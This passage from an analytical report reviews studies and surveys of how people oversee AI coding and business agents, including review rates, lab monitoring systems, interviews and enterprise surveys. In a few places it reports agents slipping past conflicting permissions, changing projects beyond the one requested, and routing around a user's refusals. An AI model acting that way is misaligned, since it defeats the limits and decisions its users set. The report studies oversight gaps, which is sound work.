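People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A manager who looked only at how hard the reviewers were working would have missed that increase.

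Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with the agents' work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely as the others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. The fall in coverage seems to come from the volume of code and the company's decision to send more of it to automated reviewers.

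The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use. Human review has become a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

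Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and often contribute to, leave even more of their AI-assisted code without recorded review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with a coding agent to pull requests without detected AI involvement from the same projects and period. Among merged pull requests, 79% of those written with an agent had no review or comment from anyone except the author or a bot, compared with 20% of those without detected AI involvement.

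The contrast was sharpest for newcomers, people who had written none of the project's existing code. Projects normally examine newcomers' work closely, but by Gao and colleagues' counts, 87% of newcomers' merged AI-co-authored pull requests had no such feedback (their summary gives about 80%, which is closer to the figure for all contributors). Newcomers' AI-co-authored pull requests took about four hours to merge on average, compared with nearly four days for their human-only ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have used agents for easy tasks that needed little review, but they did not test this. They also did not link the same person's different usernames, so some of the newcomers may have been established contributors.

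Pull requests from the agents' own accounts received far more attention. Fewer than 2% of those merged lacked human feedback, and projects rejected nearly half of all those submitted. When a pull request carries a person's name, others may assume that this person has already checked the agent's work. The person may well have done so, but the record contains no evidence of it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Both teams used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so this is weaker confirmation than a separate dataset would give. Duma and colleagues also note that project maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

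*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller gap in more recent work on code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. For contributors the researchers call "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

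When people review agents' code, they may put more work into it than into human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The share of agents' code that people review could still be low, because such a dataset only includes conversations from reviews that somebody has started.

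### Agents inside the AI laboratories

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how people supervise them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation work 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who only supervised could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of an agent's work.

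OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks and whether people had intervened. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents still needed considerable help with long tasks, even at a company whose staff know them well. But OpenAI doesn't separate correcting an agent's mistakes from other guidance, and the figure leaves out tasks that failed, including any that failed because nobody intervened.

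In its February study, Anthropic reported that the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so an error it overlooked could have counted as a success.

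By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, but the definition doesn't specify how closely. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages.

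Much of the direct checking is automated. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. Raj reports that in August the monitor blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them went to a person.

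No staff could carefully read 100,000 transcripts a week, so some automated selection is unavoidable. As a result, people see only about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and human oversight depends on how well the software ranks the rest. The block rate doesn't show how well the software ranks transcripts, because it includes false alarms and excludes harmful actions that the monitor allowed. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators verify its safety practices. They could measure how much the monitors miss by planting known errors, as an insurer might to test its human reviewers.

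## What people who build and use agents report

Usage records show how often people approve, interrupt and review, but researchers mostly have to guess at the reasons. Interviews and surveys can supply some of those reasons. They also cover agents that leave no public record, such as those inside banks and insurers. Researchers have recently interviewed or surveyed both the engineers who build agents for companies and the people who work with those agents.

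### How builders limit their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in full production and six running a pilot, and collected 306 responses to an online survey. The main results come from the 86 responses that described a system in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip any question, so many figures are based on far fewer than 86 responses.

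Pan and colleagues asked teams about the autonomy of the systems they had chosen to run, and 60 respondents answered. In 68% of their systems, the agent runs for at most about ten steps before it needs input from its user, and in 47% it runs for fewer than five. About 19 systems can run for more than about ten steps. Staufer and colleagues instead rated enterprise platforms by what a customer could set up.

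The survey asked how many steps an agent could take until "user input is required". That input may just be the user's next request, although Pan and colleagues report the answers as steps before human intervention, which suggests a check. For example, a claims agent that looks up a policy in three steps and then waits for another question would count as requiring input after three steps, even if nobody had checked its answer. The input may not even come from a person, since the main user of 7.5% of deployed systems is other software. The 68% figure is therefore a better measure of how many agents run for only a few steps than of how many are supervised.

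In the interviews, teams said they keep runs short because agents make more mistakes as tasks become more complex, plan unpredictably, and take too long if nobody caps the number of steps. Reliability is their main worry. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first and only one (3%) chose transparency and governance. Teams set these limits mainly to make the product work, so they might loosen them once they believed the agent had become reliable. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a design principle, but a survey of current systems cannot show whether it will.

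Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the order of the work in advance. One built an agent that helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. This team has a particular reason for caution, because the agent's mistakes surface late, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. A language model scores the confidence of each answer. Experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the others, because they might otherwise never see mistakes that received high scores.

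Another team's agent diagnoses faults in running computer systems. It can read those systems but not change them, so it writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides what to do. The agent cannot break anything itself, but a hurried engineer could still carry out a bad recommendation. Six teams use read-only agents like this one.

Only one team lets its agent explore freely. The agent converts programs to work with a different version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox, and its changes must pass automated checks before they leave the sandbox. Software can quickly detect a program that doesn't run, but not a wrong judgement about medical necessity. The arrangement resembles the closed environments in which Feng and colleagues would accept level 5 autonomy.

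Technical limits can also fail. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Prototypes and research systems tend to run for more steps than deployed agents. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams reduce autonomy as they approach deployment. But they compared different systems at one point in time, so another possible explanation is that the most autonomous prototypes never reach customers.

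### What "human evaluation" covers

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. The figure means that 23 of 31 systems used some human method. Respondents could select every method that gave them confidence in the agent's output, and the question did not ask which was the most important. The human methods included expert review, ratings from outside reviewers, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the agent fail. A team can do the last two before launch without ever reviewing a customer's case. Even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

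The interviews are better evidence of daily checks. Several teams said that experts approve an agent's suggestions before anyone acts on them. Every team that used a language model as a judge also had people review some of the output. In the survey, 52% of systems used such a judge, and 39% combined one with human checks.

The sample probably favours well-run projects. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, social media, industry events and an online course at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the teams they interviewed are in the Americas. Companies could refuse to take part, and the main results exclude agents already withdrawn from service. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

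The data are also 11 to 18 months old, and newer models have since replaced the ones teams were using, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. According to Anthropic's usage data, the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length in late 2025. The share of systems with short runs may therefore have fallen.

### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then tested the themes from those interviews in a survey of 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions and oversight.

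The table shows the four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues identified, with the closest figures from the later survey. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Form of oversight | What developers do | What makes it difficult | Share in the survey by Salerno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Write standing instructions, restrict tools, list forbidden actions | They know little about how the agent works or handles data | 50.5% set limits in advance |
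| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split up the task, write the key piece of code | They cannot tell how much they need to spell out | No matching figure |
| Live monitoring | Watch the agent's log or reasoning, pause it or stop it | Its explanations can be wrong, and corrections often fail | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop it; 30.8% review changes step by step |
| Later review | Read the changes, run tests, ask for repairs | They did not write the code, and every repair needs a new review | 52.3% check after completion |

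Developers put very different amounts of effort into controlling agents beforehand. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings. A third developer's control depended on decisions made elsewhere in the company, because they had to ask another team to set up the agent and did not choose its model.

Joint planning is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but developers don't always know which details an agent will miss. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might write a program for exactly that route, whereas an experienced programmer would make the length of the stop adjustable.

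The developers interviewed in 2025 rarely monitored agents live. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that usually took a minute or less. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer couldn't correct the agent by redirecting it and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

A year later, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but they were not necessarily watching more closely, since someone who had stopped an agent twice in a year could have given that answer. Only 30.8% reviewed changes step by step, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. These groups can overlap because a programmer may let an agent work on a test file unmonitored but follow every step when it works on a payment system.

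The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study discussed reviewing the agent's work afterward more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent work freely on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. When a reviewer asks for a fix, the agent may also change parts that were already correct, so the reviewer has to read everything again.

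### Shortcuts in later review

Few people have time to inspect everything an agent produces. Several developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if an agent's plan looks right, they assume that the agent followed it and that the result is sound. But an agent processing claims can misread an invoice even when its plan is flawless.

Developers also take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Tests are better evidence than a plan because they run the finished program, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. Suppose the insurer tests whether each payment equals the invoice total minus the deductible. An agent that misreads a $1,900 invoice as $9,100 and pays $8,850 will pass. One developer argued that people could stop reading agents' code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then have to check the tests as carefully as they used to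 check the code.

Others skim the agent's summary, its explanations or the names of the functions it wrote. Skimming can reveal a missing file but is less likely to reveal a wrong number.

Developers also tend to trust the agent on subjects they don't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit", but he may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying of the shortcuts, because it weakens scrutiny where the user is least able to spot an error.

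Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can fully check. That seems fair to the developers, but the interviews didn't measure how many errors got through, so we can't tell from them which shortcuts are safe enough.

### What users will and will not permit

Programmers are most willing to grant access that can do little damage. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more comfortable with read-only access than with other permissions. Most were also more willing to approve a request if the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or its access had clear limits (81.3%).

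Respondents most often rule out giving agents private data or control of the whole computer. Of the 107 surveyed, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant it administrator rights. Although 69.2% are less likely to let an agent delete files, only 23.4% would never allow it, perhaps because deleted files can be restored from a backup.

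Companies are less strict about data than people who would never show an agent their own email. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed systems for which respondents answered a question on data retrieved confidential or sensitive information. One healthcare team relied on a contract that barred the model's provider from training on the team's records.

Agents can also do things the user did not want while staying within their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by a different route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that finding another route is often useful, so they recommend letting users distinguish between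 refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a claims handler who rejects a payment of $1,500 should be able to specify whether the agent may send three payments of $500 instead.

### Time pressure and familiarity

Deadlines can lead people to review an agent's work less carefully. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver some work, they would have the agent generate everything, test whether it ran, and release it without reading any of it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushed. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning, or skipped it, because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues did not measure how many extra mistakes this let through, but a company that rewards speed may get much less review than its procedures call for.

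Approval prompts reduce the speed that makes agents attractive. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose. Among respondents, 33.6% skimmed permission requests and 20.6% approved them by default. The share who said they had become less careful over time was also 33.6%, and this decline in care is consistent with approval fatigue.

Some respondents (31.8%) also watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. Experience is a reasonable guide, but a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. If an agent gets one claim in 200 wrong and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting the first 20 right, so its handler could start watching less closely before it makes a mistake.

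Most respondents (70.1%) paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This extra attention helps only if people can recognise the risky cases, and a letter that wrongly refuses a claim may look routine.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Programmers can often run a test or undo a change, which makes their experience an uncertain guide to other work. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, instead draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They conclude that effective oversight has four components:

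- Adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do.
- Sufficient observation of its actions.
- Meaningful control over its behaviour.
- Timely intervention when it fails.

To intervene in an agent's work, a person has to know enough about what agents do, see enough of what this one did, and have enough control to change it. Suppose an agent prepares data for a study and drops every sample with a missing value. A biologist who doesn't know that agents do this won't look for it. If the log records only that the agent cleaned the data, she can't see that it dropped samples. If she can't change the agent's method, she can't fix the problem even if she spots it. She also has to act before her colleagues build further analyses on the reduced data.

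This list overlaps with Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Knowledge and observation together provide epistemic access, and control corresponds to causal power. Passi and Singh emphasize timing more, because agents work quickly and a small mistake can spread through several systems. But none of their components corresponds directly to self-control or the right intentions, and the programmers who stopped reading under deadline pressure lacked at least one of those two.

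Part of their answer is to have builders and deployers share responsibility for oversight. Singh, in a talk also titled *The Oversight Fallacy*, says institutions should provide audit rights, clear accountability, training, and real authority to pause, redirect or contest an agent's work. With that authority, the biologist could delay a study without justifying herself to an impatient manager.

A study of a single laboratory can show how oversight breaks down but not how often. Its findings agree with the developer interviews, but Passi is an author of both studies, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent researchers.

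### Builders' and users' accounts compared

Because builders describe the limits they designed and users describe what they do under them, their accounts can differ even when both are truthful. A builder may report that an expert approves every recommendation, while the expert reports skimming most of them. Pan and colleagues would count that system as having human evaluation, although its approval step might catch few errors.

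However, these accounts come from different settings. The systems in Pan and colleagues' survey span 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services, while Dhanorkar and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues studied people who work in software. None of the studies examined both the builders and the users of the same deployment, so their figures can't be combined to estimate how many approval steps involve someone reading carefully. Programmers may oversee agents better than most people because they understand the technology and have tools for comparing versions. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people who understand agents less well to have more difficulty.

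### Where self-report may flatter

Interviews can show that a practice exists. They are most convincing when someone admits to a failing, such as a programmer who says they released code without reading it, because that person has little to gain from making it up.

The percentages are less reliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. While 73.9% said they manually reviewed an agent's changes, 52.3% selected checking the finished result as one of their oversight methods. The questions differed, and some people review changes as they appear, which may explain part of the gaps. Even so, a company could make its oversight look better by reporting the more favourable answer.

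People may also misjudge how well they understand an agent. In the same survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually understand less than they think they do. They also cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although the developers believed they had become more productive.

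Builders may give a favourable account because they are proud of the controls they designed or because their companies want customers to trust the product. Pan and colleagues reduced the commercial incentive by keeping every case anonymous, but they still had to rely on what teams told them. The researchers are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems. Such an audit could compare a team's description of its approval step with a log of how long reviewers spent on each request and how often they rejected one.

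## What company surveys show across industries

Interviews with programmers reveal little about how banks, hospitals or shops supervise agents, but company surveys reach these industries. Several surveys from 2026 asked managers how much their agents may do without approval. Most sponsors are consultancies or software companies that sell help with AI. No regulator or statistical office, which could draw a representative sample or check answers against records, ran any of the surveys discussed here. According to Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026), industry research is faster and covers more of what managers want to know, while academic studies are more transparent and rigorous.

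### How much authority companies give agents

One of the most detailed surveys comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026). In July and August 2026, EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,606 executives and 148 senior government officials in 25 countries. All of them had at least moderate responsibility for AI at an organisation that already used agents and had annual revenue or a budget of at least $250 million. The results therefore don't cover small firms or large ones that weren't using agents.

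Of these organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. More use agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as summarising documents (83%) and for work with customers (60%), and fewer let them initiate financial transactions (21%) or sign and execute contracts (19%).

Whether a decision is "material" is partly a matter of opinion, so two insurers with the same agent could give EY different answers. A large insurer might not consider a single $1,650 payment for a burst pipe material, but 40,000 such payments a year would cost it $66 million.

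A survey for the technology consultancy Avanade produced higher figures. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, it covered 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five categories of AI, between 54% and 59% said the systems their teams used could either act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval.

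Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company, found much less agent autonomy in its survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and 12 industries. Only 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions at once without human approval, the Russian trade publication Sostav reports.

### Why both 10% and more than half can be right

Avanade's figures include many systems that are not agents, such as chatbots, predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office routines). A company could answer "yes" if it had only a chatbot that answers questions without routine review. TCS counted only agents, and only where they decide independently in several functions.

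The surveys also differ in scope. Managers in Avanade's survey reported on their own teams, while the TCS figure describes what whole organisations permit. If one department in a large company lets its agents work alone, its manager could truthfully report autonomy to Avanade, but the company would still not count towards TCS's 10%.

Two other surveys suggest that people remain closely involved. Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies, and HFS Research surveyed 545 senior executives in 11 industries. Nearly 80% of the organisations ran agents in supervised modes, with people keeping final approval over most actions, according to Digital Terminal's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Transform Business Operations*. In the second survey, reported by Business Wire, 95% of organisations did not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review.

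Suppose an insurer has a chatbot that answers questions about its opening hours and an agent that handles claims. The agent pays claims of up to $1,000 by itself. It prepares larger claims, which are the majority, for a handler to approve. The table shows how this one company would fit into each survey.

| Survey | Published result | Would the insurer be included? |
|---|---|---|
| Avanade | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, have systems that act without routine review or approval | Yes, because of the chatbot alone |
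| EY | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions | Yes, if its managers consider the small payments material |
| TCS | 10% let agents decide in several functions without approval | No, because the agent decides only about claims |
| Genpact and HFS | Nearly 80% keep human approval over most actions | Yes, because a handler approves most payments |
| Business Wire | 95% do not permit fully autonomous high-stakes decisions | Yes, if its managers consider only the large payments high-stakes |

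The gap between EY's 41% and the 5% left over in the Business Wire survey is harder to explain. If the two samples were alike, most of EY's 41% would have to be organisations that review the agents' decisions or don't regard them as high-stakes. Companies judge the stakes themselves, and an insurer may see refusing an $800 claim as trivial when it matters to the family that made it. Neither figure is good evidence of how many consequential decisions go unreviewed.

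### How quickly the answers change

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. The share of organisations with autonomous agents that let them make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Because this measure combines current practice with plans, the fall could come entirely from companies that changed their plans. A drop of 19 percentage points in one month is also large enough to suggest that the two groups of respondents differed.

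A year earlier, opinion had instead moved toward giving agents more autonomy. According to PYMNTS (2026), nearly all the firms it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents any meaningful authority, but by November nearly 40% of product leaders would allow some autonomous access.

Companies' use of agents doesn't always match their trust in them. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries for the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% trusted agentic AI. EY found the reverse for financial transactions. About a third of its respondents trusted agents to act on these without prior approval, but only 21% let agents initiate them. A company's own rules, or its bank's, may prevent it from letting an agent make payments even if it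 believes the agent is reliable.

Deloitte (2026) found that 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with people overseeing them. According to Insurance-Canada.ca's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning*, Deloitte surveyed 501 managers and executives in the United States whose organisations were at least piloting agents, so its sample may leave out sceptics.

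### Whether companies can notice and stop a mistake

In EY's survey, 65% of organisations report that they can immediately halt an agent or withdraw its access, and 52% report that they monitor most or all of their agents live. Only 6% have what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning that they report monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents. The figure is so low partly because an organisation must have all three capabilities. For example, an insurer that monitors its claims agent and detects wrong payments but cannot recover the money would not qualify.

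In a survey for the security company Cequence, 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps, according to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. This is compatible with EY's 65%, because the insurer may be able to switch its agent off in a second and still take until the next morning to discover that it has been misreading invoices.

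Companies were much more confident than these capabilities would justify. In the Cequence survey, 92% of respondents were confident in their governance frameworks, but only 34% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it tried to act. The others relied mostly on periodic reviews or permissions granted once at the start. Cequence sells software that makes this check, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. A one-time permission may be adequate for an agent that can only read opening hours, but it is riskier for an agent that makes payments.

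In EY's survey, 62% of respondents said that capable human judgement covered most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent. The answers don't establish what the people overseeing the agents actually do. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva compares many such arrangements to a form that people sign without reading. He argues that a company must name the person responsible and let that person stop the agent without being penalised. The analyst Fern Halper says that if agents take over the work of junior staff, fewer people will learn enough to resolve the difficult cases that agents pass on.

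In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an agent issue or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remediation. But EY did not measure severity, and it included wrong actions that were blocked before they had any effect. If a handler rejects a bad payment, for example, that counts as a near miss even though the safeguard worked.

IBM (2026) asked 2,000 senior technology executives a similar question between January and April. Their answers averaged 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year. An incident was an unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct. About 17% of incidents, or roughly nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. The total looks low for large companies, given that the claims agent in the earlier example alone made 200 wrong decisions a year. Either most companies' agents do little consequential work,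 or the executives never hear about most corrections.

### Differences between industries

Figures for single industries are scarce, and the ones that exist measure different things.

**Finance.** Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery* summarises a survey of about 500 organisations by the consultancy McKinsey in December 2025 and January 2026. In financial services, 41% of organisations reached at least the third level of maturity in governing agents, compared with about 30% overall. Only technology, media and telecommunications did better. A bank with good controls might use them to justify giving its agents more freedom, so greater maturity does not necessarily mean closer supervision.

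**Technology.** More than half of the technology firms in the PYMNTS survey were open to autonomous agents, and nearly a third were prepared to let agents carry out work across functions with full rights. In a separate poll of 500 US technology leaders, EY (2026) found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. The industry still ranked high in McKinsey's survey, which is possible because a company can have an excellent central policy even if half its departments start projects without consulting anyone.

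**Retail.** TCS (2026) surveyed more than 800 senior retail executives in 18 countries. Only 24% were using AI for autonomous decisions, and 85% had not started introducing or planning systems of several cooperating agents.

These surveys provide no comparable figures for health care, government, law or manufacturing. Avanade's sample included health care and manufacturing, but its results on autonomy combine all seven of its sectors. EY surveyed 148 government officials, which is too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The nearest figures for law concern legal acts by companies in general, such as the 19% that let agents sign contracts, so they don't show how law firms supervise agents.

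How much harm an error would do, and how easily the company can reverse it, probably explain some of the caution. Among organisations without EY's full chain of control, 33% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, and 24% trusted them to do so with regulatory filings. Among those with the full chain, the figures were 54% and 46%. An insurer, for example, can often recover an overpayment from an honest customer, but it may face a penalty for a false statement to its regulator even if it corrects the statement a week later.

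Professional duties also give people a reason to check an agent that is usually right, because a doctor or lawyer remains answerable for her work even when an agent did most of it. The healthcare team that Pan and colleagues interviewed fits this pattern, as it has experts check some of its agent's answers.

Slow adoption is a more likely reason for retailers' low figures than either of these explanations. A shop can usually return surplus stock, so one would expect retailers to allow agents more autonomy than banks do.

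Many companies also set their rules by type of decision, which industry averages don't show. Babak Hodjat of the IT company Cognizant told TechTarget that people there must approve transactions that agents initiate, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation and ethics. Cognizant is delegating more as its trust in the agents grows, and sometimes has one agent decide which of another agent's transactions a person should see. Leiva proposes leaving rule-bound work such as parcel routing to the agent, sending exceptions to a person for review, and reserving legal and ethical decisions for people. Under his proposal, a hospital might let an agent reorder gloves but not change a prescription.

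### How many companies have governance in place

The most widely quoted figure on agent governance comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), in which 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries and six industries in August and September 2025. The report prints the questions behind its charts but not the one behind this figure, and it does not define "mature", so one respondent may have been thinking of a written policy and another of live monitoring. It also does not break the 21% down by industry.

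Deloitte compares the 21% of companies that have mature governance with the 74% that expect to use agents at least moderately within two years, and concludes that agents are "scaling faster than the guardrails". This compares current governance with expected future use. At the time of the survey, only 23% of companies used agents at least moderately, which is close to the share with mature governance. If most of those companies lacked mature governance, the problem would already be serious, but Deloitte doesn't report how much the two groups overlap.

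OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, asked more directly whether companies set up governance before encouraging the use of agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*, 87% of respondents said their organisations encouraged the use of agents, 47% with defined governance, oversight and controls in place and 40% while these were still developing. "Still developing" could mean that a company lacks only a finished audit procedure, or that it has almost nothing. Only 17% rated their overall AI governance at the highest level of maturity. The previous edition of the survey, described in OneTrust's *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025), covered 1,250 governance executives, so this edition's respondents may also know their companies' policies better than their practice.

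HFS Research (2026) placed 80% of 505 large companies in the first two of four stages of agent use, and 6% in the last stage, where governance is strong and managers are comfortable with autonomous decisions. The match with EY's 6% is probably a coincidence, since the two surveys used different criteria.

#### Inventories

A company can't supervise agents it doesn't know it has. An AI leader interviewed by Deloitte discovered that their organisation had no clear inventory of the tools and models in use, because teams had built them without central tracking. In IBM's survey, 70% of executives said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

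None of these figures measures how many companies keep agent inventories, but other surveys suggest that many inventories would be incomplete. EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy agents on their own in some form, and that only 60% of those companies had formal, organisation-wide policies for it. About a quarter of all the companies therefore allowed the practice without such a policy. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 respondents for the software company AvePoint, found that the share of organisations that didn't know whether staff used unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. Some of these organisations may have become more honest about what they don't know.

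Inventories also need to include agents that nobody uses any more. In the Cequence survey, companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those agents still had working passwords or access keys. If the insurer drops a trial of a claims agent but doesn't revoke its access to the payment system, an attacker could use that access when no employee is watching.

#### Named owners

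Ownership is often unclear even where a company knows about an agent. Only 5% of OneTrust's respondents said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system, though a company could fall short of that standard and still name an owner for each agent. In Avanade's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had caused confusion about who owned a decision.

Two-thirds of the executives in IBM's survey said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The legal scholar Fink's term "liability sponge" fits some of them, although a chief technology officer has more power to change this situation than a claims handler does.

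#### Published standards

Deloitte's report and the announcements by EY and IBM don't give the share of companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Surveys would need to ask about the two separately because only the ISO answer could be readily checked. Outside auditors issue ISO certificates, whereas a company can say that it "uses" the NIST framework after adopting only a few of its recommendations. Maturity scores can't replace either figure, because each sponsor uses its own scale.

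### Whether stronger controls bring better results

Several survey sponsors report that companies with stronger controls get better results. Among organisations in EY's survey that had experienced an incorrect agent action, 77% of those with the full chain of control stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of those without it. Organisations with the full chain were also more likely to name time or cost savings among their agents' most valuable outcomes (64% against 39%).

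EY states that these are correlations, that it did not audit the answers, and that its definition does not measure whether the controls work. The group with the full chain is also small, at about 105 organisations (six per cent of 1,754), and fewer still will have reported an incorrect action.

The same person described both the controls and the results, so an optimistic executive could have given favourable answers about both. Executives' judgements about controls may also be unreliable. When EY asked 975 executives in 2025 to identify the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% answered correctly on average, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

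Poor monitoring could instead make the advantage of good controls look smaller in EY's figures than it is. An organisation that fails to notice a wrong payment will not report that it got through, so the 62% may be too high.

The figures on savings are weaker evidence than those on containment. EY asked respondents which outcomes they valued most and did not measure how much they saved. A company that valued better customer service above lower costs could have saved just as much.

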